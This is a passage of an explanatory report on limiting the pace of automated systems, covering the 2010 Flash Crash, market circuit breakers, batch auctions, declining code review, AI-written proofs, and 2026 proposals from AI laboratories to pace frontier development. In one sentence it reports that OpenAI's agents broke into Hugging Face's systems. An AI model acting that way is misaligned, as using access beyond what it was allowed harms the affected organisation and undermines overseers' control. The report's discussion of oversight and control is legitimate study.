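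The report did not settle what caused the crash. In April 2015, according to FIA (2015), an industry publisher, American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a day trader in London, with conduct that had contributed to it. They accused him of "spoofing", or misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders he did not intend to fill. Nine months later, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) concluded in *The Flash Crash* that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They thought that Waddell & Reed's sale, on a day when traders were so nervous, was enough to cause it. When a judge sentenced Sarao to a year of home detention in 2020, the Los Angeles Times, in *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, still reported only that his trades "may have contributed".

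The five-second halt may not have caused the recovery, although regulators believed it did. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of some trades reached the public data feed with growing delays as prices fell. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label these trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again. The researchers call this explanation preliminary and accept that the halt may have been necessary for the data to be corrected. The question is hard to settle because the event cannot be repeated and outside analysts cannot inspect the trading programs.

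Better record-keeping did more for understanding than any other reform. In May 2010 the SEC proposed a Consolidated Audit Trail, a single record of orders across American markets. Berman said that with such a record he could have explained the crash months earlier. The trail shows who placed which order and when, but not why a program placed it. Regulators are still working out how to run it. WatersTechnology's *Flash Flood* reports that the SEC's chairman wants the agency to take direct control in 2027.

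### Halting the whole market

American exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in a day. Their official purpose, as quoted by the exchange operator IEX, included an "enhanced opportunity to assess information" during extreme price movements. The original rules called for halts of one or two hours, but the exchanges had shortened these before the first halt took place in 1997.

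The market-wide rules did nothing in the Flash Crash. The Dow's fall reached about 9%, just short of the 10% that would have triggered a halt, and by then it was too late in the day for that trigger to apply. The exchanges and their industry advisers set out the current rules, which date from 2012, in the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The rules compare the S&P 500 with its value at the previous day's close:

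- A fall of 7% before 3:25 p.m. halts trading for 15 minutes.
- A fall of 13% before 3:25 p.m. halts it for another 15 minutes.
- A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the day.

The 7% trigger halted trading four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread:

| Date | When the halt began | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
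| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Prices fell further after every halt, but trading became more orderly. The working group found that prices fluctuated less from second to second once trading resumed, and that every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. In a 2022 paper announced by DerivSource, the World Federation of Exchanges found that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after the halts.

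In both studies, exchanges assessed their own rules, and neither study can show what would have happened without the halts. Three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening, and trading usually settles down after the first few minutes of the day anyway. The evidence that halts did no serious harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that they calmed the market.

The most successful halts in this record worked without anyone learning much during them. The fifteen-minute halts in March 2020 were long enough for a professional to read the news, call a client and check that the software was working, but traders already knew that the pandemic was driving prices down. In May 2010, traders didn't know why prices were falling, and the E-mini halt lasted only five seconds.

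After the Flash Crash, the SEC also approved trading pauses for individual shares, initially triggered when a price moved by 10% within five minutes. Exchanges later replaced these pauses with price bands, which prevent trades too far from recent prices. The bands make it very hard for a $40 share to trade at one cent, even if nobody knows why someone is offering it at that price.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

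China introduced a similar rule on 4 January 2016. If the CSI 300 index of large companies rose or fell by 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if the change reached 7%, the market closed for the day. The index hit both limits that afternoon. CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016) describes how prices plunged again as soon as trading resumed after the first halt.

Three days later the market closed early again, after only 13 minutes of trading, according to Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016). The authorities withdrew the rule that night. A spokesman for the regulator, quoted by Fortune (2016), said the rule was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good.

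The Conversation explains how the prospect of a trading halt can speed up selling. Suppose the index is down 6% and a shareholder needs cash that day. If the index falls one more percentage point, she won't be able to sell until the next day, so she sells now. If enough shareholders do the same, their selling triggers the halt. Economists call this the *magnet effect*, and they disagree about how much it contributed to the slump in China.

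The United States had a similar experience earlier, on 27 October 1997, when a fall of about 4.5% stopped trading for half an hour. When trading resumed, prices kept falling, and 24 minutes later a second trigger closed the market for the day with the Dow down about 7%. American officials concluded that the triggers were too low. The two triggers were also close together, and the second ended trading for the day. Both features, which China's rule shared, may have added to the selling.

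The MWCB Working Group found no sign of a magnet effect in March 2020. After passing the 7% trigger, the S&P 500 stopped falling at four different levels between 8% and 12.2%, and it never reached the next trigger at 13%. However, that trigger was six points away and would have stopped trading for only 15 minutes. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% trigger, which closes the market for the day, as China's second trigger did.

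### A delay of 350 microseconds

The American exchange IEX slows trading even when markets are calm. Incoming orders pass through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). IEX does this to stop fast traders from exploiting prices that are slightly out of date.

Suppose an investor has an order on IEX to sell shares at the midpoint of the best prices on all exchanges, currently $10.01. Prices elsewhere jump, and the midpoint rises to $10.05. A fast trader notices first and tries to buy the investor's shares for $10.01. While his order travels through the coil, IEX receives the new prices through a connection that doesn't have the delay and raises the investor's price to $10.05, so the trader loses his chance to make four cents a share.

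This works only because the delay is unequal. If IEX also delayed its own information by 350 microseconds, the fast trader would still arrive first.

A person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on. That is roughly 700 times as long as the coil's delay, so nobody can read or reconsider anything during the delay. The coil protects investors from faster machines, but it doesn't help them understand the market.

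### Auctions instead of races

In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2021), Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill measured how often traders race to exploit an outdated price. Ordinary market data record only the winners, but the researchers had the messages that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, they had 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015.

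Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of wins and losses. An average race was worth very little, but they estimated that the races together added 50p to the cost of a £10,000 trade. Across the world's stock markets, about $5 billion a year was at stake.

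In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed ending these races with *frequent batch auctions*. Most exchanges process orders one at a time, as they arrive. In a batch auction, an exchange would instead collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, then clear them together at a single price.

Suppose a dealer is offering 100 shares at $10.01 when news makes them worth $10.06. The dealer rushes to withdraw the offer, and a trader rushes to accept it. In continuous trading, the trader makes $5 at the dealer's expense if his message arrives just a microsecond before the dealer's. Dealers know they will lose some of these races, so they charge all their customers slightly more.

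With an auction every tenth of a second, or 100,000 microseconds, the dealer usually has plenty of time to withdraw. Being a microsecond faster helps the trader only if the news comes so close to the end of the interval that he can respond in time and the dealer can't. If the news is equally likely to come at any moment:

**chance that the faster trader benefits = speed advantage ÷ time between auctions**

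Here, that is 1 ÷ 100,000, whereas in continuous trading the faster trader would have won every time. Even if the dealer is too late, traders have to compete on price. Suppose two traders bid for the 100 shares, one offering up to $10.05 and the other up to $10.06. The higher bidder gets the shares and pays at least $10.05, because at any lower price both would want them. The dealer loses at most $1 instead of $5, and it doesn't matter whose bid arrived first.

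Ending the races between high-speed traders would remove an unfair advantage. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that it would also reduce the market's cost of liquidity, a measure of trading costs, by 17%. But the large stock exchanges still trade continuously for most of the day, so this figure is a prediction based on the existing races, not a measured result.

Batch auctions might also make markets a little more intelligible. According to slides published by the New York Fed, they simplify the market for regulators and investors. Investigators would no longer have to work out which of two messages arrived first within an interval, which traders told Berman's team was impossible at the level of milliseconds. They would still have a lot to examine, because a trading day of six and a half hours would contain 234,000 auctions for each stock. An exchange that used batch auctions would also still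 need a circuit breaker, because 2,700 auctions could have taken place during the four and a half minutes of the Flash Crash.

### Regulators and AI trading

AI agents that can trade without supervision have revived the question of how to stop a cascade. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February discussion among members from banks, technology companies and universities, whose views are not Bank policy. Members thought agents might act too quickly for existing kill switches and circuit breakers. Some worried that a kill switch could do damage, for example by blocking payments across the financial system. Others asked whether AI added anything new to the risks of older trading programs. One answer was that AI systems can respond differently to the same input, which makes them harder to predict.

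In June the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, told central bankers in Portugal that AI was reshaping finance quickly (*Agents of change*, 2026). Euronext quotes her as saying that relying on a human to oversee every action by an agent is "unlikely to be realistic". The Bank was considering circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. According to Computer Weekly, the Bank was also working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to simulate what makes agents copy one another.

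These proposals would limit pace without making individual trades intelligible. Breeden seems right to give up on human approval of every trade, because people could not have kept up even with the trading programs of 2010. Speed is a more serious concern for switches that a person has to operate than for automatic halts. In March 2020, CME staff stopped trading in related futures by hand, about a minute after each market-wide halt began. Traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts during those delays. An automatic rule would have eliminated most of the delay, however fast the traders were.

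### From markets to decisions about people

If a benefits agency halts its software when terminations surge, the halt should cover every connected system, because trading firms made the Flash Crash worse by pausing at different times and in different ways. The agency should also expect people to change their behaviour as the limit approaches. A manager who knows the system will stop at 2,000 terminations might rush through the ones he wants most, as shareholders in China may have rushed to sell.

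The approach behind batch auctions is useful wherever people compete to respond first. If a delivery platform offers shifts to whoever taps the screen soonest, couriers with better phones or automated tapping software will get the best ones. The platform could instead collect requests for an hour and then allocate the shifts together by a published rule, such as priority for couriers who have had the fewest hours that week. A courier who was riding when the offer appeared would have the same chance as one who was looking at her phone.

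Lessons from markets are much harder to apply to contesting a decision. Share prices can recover within minutes when buyers return, but a wrongly closed account stays closed until somebody reopens it. A halt would prevent further closures but wouldn't reverse earlier ones. Exchanges can cancel some bad trades, as American options exchanges did with about 5,000 that went through after the March 2020 halts began. A benefits agency would likewise need a way to restore payments it had stopped before the halt.

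Chesterman doubts that trading halts can solve every problem of speed, and decisions about individuals support his view. A halt treats everyone in the market alike, and trading can resume without anyone hearing a trader's side. A courier contesting a decision about her needs someone to look at her photographs and delivery records, which she may need several days to collect. A fifteen-minute pause might be enough for a bank with a trading desk and a legal department, but the courier could spend all of it waiting to speak to someone by phone.

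## Is human understanding falling behind what AI produces?

A delivery company can tell a courier why it closed her account only if somebody there understands its software. As AI writes more of that software, the company's engineers may understand it little better than she does. The best evidence on whether this is happening comes from software, where public records show how much attention people pay to one another's code, and from mathematics, where readers may not understand a result even when it is certain to be correct.

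### Three times as much code to review

Programmers on a shared project usually submit each change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can read and comment on before anyone merges it into the project. To see whether reviewers are keeping up, Bodkin and colleagues collected the public records of 2,135 repositories (online stores of a project's code) from 224 organisations with prominent AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI agents wrote much code, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026.

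Among 337 people who contributed regularly, the median amount of code submitted rose from about 6,300 lines a quarter to 17,700, an increase of 183%. Meanwhile, people went on reviewing about 80% of the merged changes that showed no sign of AI use. This offers limited reassurance, because a change counts as reviewed if one person other than its author gave it a formal review, however brief.

The decline in review comments is more worrying. In early 2024, reviewers left about four comments for every 1,000 lines they reviewed. By June 2026, they left 1.8 on changes with no detected AI use (46% of the earlier rate) and 1.4 on changes with detected AI use (36%).

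Most of this fall happened because the changes got longer. The monthly figures imply that a reviewed change with no detected AI use averaged about 370 lines in early 2024 and 600 in June 2026. Reviewers left an average of 1.45 comments on each in 2024 and 1.10 in 2026. Changes with detected AI use were longer still in June 2026, at about 770 lines, but got nearly the same number of comments, 1.11 each.

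People seem to give each change roughly the same amount of attention, whatever its length. If so, a project could get more attention per line by capping the length of each change, at least until contributors responded by submitting more changes.

People review changes from the most prolific accounts the least. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but a fifth in June 2026, while the accounts' share of all merged changes rose from about 5% to 15%. The drop in review was much smaller among repositories that were active throughout, so part of it comes from newer projects where people review less.

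### What comments can't measure

A reviewer may understand a change and have no comments, or leave five comments about variable names without working out what the code does. The comment count also excludes discussions in meetings and comments by AI reviewers. If an AI reviewer catches the small mistakes first, people have less to point out. The line counts include automatically generated files, and more of those would lower the comment rate even if people paid as much attention as before.

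A team can also have good review figures without understanding its own software. Bodkin and colleagues describe an invented team whose software ranks experimental AI models and automatically passes on the best one. Its members review every change promptly. When an auditor asks what happens to a test run that stops early, the team leader says the software leaves it out of the ranking. In fact, the software fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a run that failed halfway could rank first.

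Comments also fell on work with no detected AI use. One likely reason is that much of this work did involve AI. The researchers detected AI mostly from labels that some coding tools leave in a project's history, but other tools leave none, and one common way of merging changes erases them. They found traces of AI in 17% of changes by spring 2026 and treat that as a minimum. Regular contributors with no detected AI use more than doubled their output, which would be surprising if none of them had used AI.

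Another reason may be that reviewers have limited time. If long AI-written changes take up more of it, they have less for everyone else's changes. The data can't separate these explanations.

The study therefore shows that code has grown faster than people's visible attention to it, at least in open-source AI projects, but it doesn't directly show that they understand less. Leading laboratories may differ, but some of the testimony Bodkin and colleagues gathered from them is not encouraging. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

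### The oversight gap

People can do more checking than ever and still fall behind. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, call the shortfall the *oversight gap*:

**oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved**

Oversight here means both understanding how an organisation develops its AI and using that understanding to control it, for instance by reviewing AI-written code for errors.

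Suppose a laboratory produces 1,000 changes a month that need close examination, and its engineers examine 800, leaving 200 unexamined. AI then triples the output to 3,000 changes, and because the engineers no longer write code, they can examine 2,000. They examine two and a half times as many changes as before, but the number left unexamined has grown to 1,000. If the AI also became so reliable that only 1,500 of the 3,000 changes needed close examination, the engineers could examine all of those.

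The review data look more like the growing gap. Leaving out the most prolific accounts, people wrote about twice as many comments in June 2026 as in an average month of early 2024, but they were reviewing nearly five times as many lines. (More repositories were active by then, which explains some of both increases.)

Chan and colleagues leave open whether automation will widen the gap. AI systems leave detailed logs of their work, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would never accept. AI could also provide better tools for checking. But a company may use AI to replace some of its researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Faster progress could also raise the stakes of each decision.

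Chan and colleagues also distinguish how much oversight a company could do from how much it does. A company may have enough skilled reviewers but assign them to the next product instead. To find out how much checking happens, they suggest that companies study defects and ask whether reviewers had examined the work that caused them. This would be better evidence than counting reviewers' comments, though it would be available only after the damage had occurred.

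### Programmers learning with AI

Reviewers also need the skill to understand what they read, and they may not acquire it if AI does the work they would have learned from. In Shen and Tamkin (2026), *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 52 programmers completed two tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. The researchers randomly gave half of them a chat assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write a full solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz without AI.

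Programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The gap is about three-quarters of a standard deviation. If the assistant made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur only about 1% of the time. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 of the quiz's 27 points, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Programmers with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

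The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer of AI-written work needs most. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the users into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average score |
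|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check and fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

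The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the programmers without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the curious ones might have learned more anyway. But the people who took longest learned least, so it is hard to believe that the low scorers lacked only time.

The researchers had told everyone to finish as fast as they could, as many employers do. The temptation to delegate was strong. In an early pilot, 35% of those told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after clearer warnings.

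*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse at the end. The help may not have caused all of this difference, because people who struggle may ask more often. But people asked more when help was cheaper, so a small cost or delay on each request might lead them to try the puzzle themselves first.

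### Correct but not understood

A mathematical proof can be certain without helping anyone understand why the result is true. Add up the odd numbers from 1, and the total is always a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and so on. One way to prove it is by algebra. If the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², the next odd number is 2*n* + 1, and

***n*² + (2*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)²**

So if the rule holds for one total, it holds for the next, and since it holds for 1, it always holds. A program can check every step, but a reader might agree with each one and still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares.

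A picture shows the answer. Adding a strip of tiles along two adjacent sides of an *n* by *n* square makes it one tile bigger each way. The strip needs *n* tiles for each side and one for the corner, which is always an odd number. Someone who has seen this can go on to ask what happens with cubes.

An AI-written proof may contain thousands of algebraic steps but no picture that explains the result, and a proof checker will still accept it. The Fields Medal-winning mathematician William Thurston argued in 1994 that mathematicians' job is to supply that kind of explanation. "What we are producing is human understanding," he wrote (quoted in Collas, 2026).

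In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced on the same day that their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. Russell Impagliazzo of the University of California San Diego had proposed it with Ramamohan Paturi about 25 years earlier, and hundreds of studies rely on it. Impagliazzo told AFP, in an interview The Standard published as *Shock, vindication, regret*, that he would have much preferred a human discoverer who could explain their thinking. He believes the thinking behind a solution is often more valuable than the solution itself.

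AFP also interviewed Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT, who were more cheerful. Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, felt vindicated and thinks the field is "absolutely worth going into". He also thinks the result could lead to much more efficient computing. People can act on a result they don't understand, as doctors do when they prescribe lithium, but they are less able to tell where else the idea behind it would work.

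### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in 88 hours using thousands of AI agents in parallel. Three days later, 25 Fields Medal winners published a joint declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argued that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. They wrote that the processes that lead to understanding "invariably take time and are based on human interaction".

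Pace is central to a complaint about AI by leading mathematicians, reported in Vedomosti's *Ведущие математики мира заявили об опасности ИИ для науки* (2026). They warned that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy the fertile ground for new ideas. They also objected that companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, identify the new methods or cite the work they build on. They worried, too, about how mathematicians would pass on their knowledge. In their view, an AI's idea is not fully alive until trained mathematicians develop it and connect it to the rest of the subject.

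More than 7,200 people had signed within five days, but not every mathematician agreed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they haven't fully understood. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a landmark of twentieth-century algebra, runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Nguyen sees a machine-checked proof as one more reliable tool, and thinks having more proofs than anyone can study forces mathematicians to decide what is worth understanding.

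Nguyen is right that nobody understands all of mathematics. But the people who wrote the classification understood their own parts of it, so a reader with a question could in principle find someone to ask, while there may be nobody to ask about an AI-written proof.

In the other reply, the Munich postdoc M. Levent Doğan blames mathematicians' own institutions. Universities judge researchers by their publication lists, and journals compete for results. He argues that it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it so well. He thinks the medallists wasted a chance to demand changes to that system.

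The dispute over Navier–Stokes suggests that companies face similar pressures. The Straits Times reported that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpoge of Anthropic had published AI-assisted results on similar equations hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after news of his project spread, and that it copied the pair's approach. OpenAI denied having had any access to their work. Whoever is right, a laboratory that spends a month writing a clear explanation of its result risks losing the credit to one that publishes without an explanation.

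### A conference that limits submissions

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted something close to a pace limit to protect understanding. Its organisers observed that AI lets people write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. In explaining the new policies, they worried about having too many papers to discuss properly, an increase in mediocre work, and speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results.

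STOC 2027 allows each person to be an author on at most five submissions. Every paper carries its authors' names and goes online for anyone to read. An author must also record a 20 to 30 minute talk explaining the main ideas and difficulties, and a paper without a video counts as withdrawn. According to the video instructions, authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but a human author must appear and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

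STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or many more without new rules. The conference's public list showed 1,665, though some of those may since have dropped out because they had no video.

Submissions doubled despite the cap, but the cap may not have failed, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. It does seem to have limited some people, since one author appears on exactly five of the first 40 numbered papers. But a cap on each author can't limit the total if more authors take part.

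The videos may prove more useful. Watching all 1,665 once, at 25 minutes each, would take about 694 hours, or seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members. Nobody could read that many proofs in the same time. But an author could rehearse a talk without understanding the work, and because the talks are recorded, reviewers can't interrupt with questions as examiners in a comprehension audit could.

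The committee will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027, so nobody can yet say whether the accepted authors understand their papers better. Even then, the organisers will struggle to tell which rule helped, because they introduced all the rules at once. The rules also don't slow the production of proofs. Authors had to post every submission publicly, so the field has 1,665 papers to absorb regardless of which ones the committee accepts.

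### AI as a teacher

An AI that can write a proof may also be able to explain it. In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), computational biologist Matthew Carter draws this lesson from chess. The best chess programs often play in ways people can't fully understand, yet today's top grandmasters are stronger than any earlier generation, partly because they study with those programs. Carter fears that AI will make discoveries nobody can interpret and therefore nobody can use, but he explicitly rejects slowing AI down. He wants AI systems designed to explain findings instead of making them, and new places to store and question what AI discovers.

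Some recent evidence supports him. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft. About 37% described taking on work that had been beyond their reach, and some described learning new skills with AI. These are self-reports, and developers can finish unfamiliar work without understanding it.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) used a more objective test, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025 to see which of them reached supervised contests that ban AI. The patterns fit the idea that people who add AI to their practice qualify, while those who replace practice with it don't. Yao warns that both groups can produce the same AI-assisted work, so an employer couldn't tell them apart by looking at it.

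In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, too, the people who asked AI for explanations learned about as much as those without AI. To show that AI *raises* understanding, researchers would need to assign people to ask it for explanations and find that they learned more than a group working without it.

Explanations also need checking. A program can verify a proof but not an explanation of why it works, and a model's account of its own reasoning can be misleading. A reader who accepts a smooth but wrong explanation may feel that she understands the result and stop looking for the right one.

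### Which causes a pace limit can reach

How fast AI produces a single piece of work seems to matter least. If the Navier–Stokes proof had taken 88 days instead of 88 hours, mathematicians would have needed just as long to understand it. Delaying the announcement is more promising, because it would give time to write the explanation that the medallists found missing.

The main cause in the software data is the volume of code, which a pace limit can reduce more directly than it can the other causes. Reviewers wrote more comments in total but could not keep up. A project could close that gap by accepting only as many lines as its members could read, though this would delay useful changes. It could also recruit more reviewers, if it could find people with the skill.

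A slower pace would only sometimes help with proofs that are hard to understand. Fewer new proofs would give mathematicians more time for each, which helps if the idea is within their reach and somebody wants to find it. If the idea is beyond them, more time won't help, and Carter's better explanations are more promising. So is opening up the methods. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, complained to Scientific American that companies keep key details private, which slowing down alone would not fix. Google DeepMind took more than a year to publish the methods behind AlphaProof, an AI model that had solved three hard competition problems in 2024.

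Programmers delegate to AI when they have to finish quickly, researchers submit more papers when universities count them, and laboratories rush when the first to announce gets the credit. A limit on numbers leaves these incentives in place, so people will look for ways around it. Requiring people to explain the work gives them a reason to understand it.

A delivery company could adopt that part of the STOC rules. Before the company launched new software for deactivating accounts, an engineer would have to explain to colleagues, in half an hour and without AI, when the software closes accounts and how it goes wrong. This would delay the launch by an afternoon if somebody already understood the software, and otherwise until somebody had learned it.

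## Can limits on the pace of AI be measured and enforced?

A delivery company can require an engineer to explain its software before a launch without anyone else's agreement, and any manager can check that the explanation took place. Slowing the laboratories that build the most capable models is much harder, because a limit on them needs a measure of progress, a trigger, someone to enforce it and rivals who comply. In the second half of 2026, staff and leaders at these laboratories proposed several such limits, mostly because they feared losing control of what they were building.

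### What the proposals would slow

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published on 28 July, employees of leading AI companies wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Willison counted 1,324 signatures. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

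In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for limits on the pace of AI because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems (Amodei, 2026). He wanted outside evaluators inside every leading laboratory, then common limits among companies in democracies, then an attempt to coordinate with China. He thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He believes today's models are worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

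On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include a waiting period before a powerful new model could help build the next. A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has discussed a similar mandatory delay before a company uses a new model for AI research. Its more detailed plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would cap the share of a company's *compute* (computing power) used to make models more capable.

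| Proposal | What it would slow | What would trigger it | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a much more capable model to build the next | Completion of that model | 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend |
| Amodei's thresholds | Training or use of models above a set capability | Safety that has not improved to match | Until it does |
| Larsen and Dean's cap | Research that makes models more capable | A fixed date, such as January 2027 | Long enough to delay an "intelligence explosion" by about a year |
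| Altman and Brockman's limits | Progress past each capability threshold | Reaching the threshold | Until developers show that their safeguards are sufficient |

The details of Amodei's plan come from Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, which notes that he suggests no values for the thresholds. Altman and Brockman give none either.

These proposals all aim mainly to keep people in control of AI. Amodei mentions time for public deliberation as a further benefit, and Altman and Brockman think society should decide how far AI may surpass people. But none would require anyone to explain a decision to the courier it affects. They could make AI more intelligible to her only indirectly, for instance by giving researchers time to discover a fault that was closing accounts like hers.

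### How much a waiting period delays

People and older models would continue research during Amodei's waiting period, so a 90-day wait would usually delay the next generation of models by less than 90 days.

Suppose building the next generation takes 2,400 units of research, of which a laboratory completes 100 a week with its old model and 200 with its new one. Without a wait, it would finish in 12 weeks. If it had to wait 12 weeks before using the new model, it would complete 1,200 units in that time and the rest in another 6 weeks. The 12-week wait would therefore cause a 6-week delay. In general, if the laboratory still has work left when the wait ends:

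**delay = length of wait × (1 − old research speed ÷ new research speed)**

If the new model made research ten times as fast, the same wait would cause a delay of nearly 11 weeks. The rule therefore delays research little when a new model speeds it up only slightly, and most when AI research is about to accelerate sharply. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on its own new models, which would cause a delay of only a week if research speed doubled.

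Two or three months is a short time to study a new model. OpenAI's engineers needed about that long to understand what their agents had been doing, so the agency's power to extend the wait may matter more than its initial length.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Altman and Brockman's limits require a measure of capability that competing laboratories can share. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one eight days earlier, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Language models first learn by predicting the next *token*, which is a word or part of one. This stage is called pretraining. *Perplexity* measures how well a model then predicts text that its developers kept out of the training data. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

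**perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)**

Suppose a model gave three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

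Pachocki reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability the models assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, when the probability would be about 50%, but he doesn't know what they will be.

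That uncertainty is one of his reasons for using perplexity. A benchmark can test only the abilities its designers thought to include, and models soon become too capable for it to measure. Perplexity has tracked progress since the early GPT models, and it works the same way no matter how much of the research is done by AI. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of computing operations would miss. Pachocki wants laboratories to agree not to cross a first limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is developing a successor to monitoring a model's visible reasoning.

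He admits several weaknesses. Laboratories test their models on different text, and OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about, and it misses improvements made after pretraining. The loss can't reach zero because some text is inherently unpredictable, but nobody knows how low it can go. Near the lowest possible value, a tiny drop could bring a large jump in ability.

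Reuters reported that the proposal also has no specific milestone and no one to verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

### Kaplan's objections

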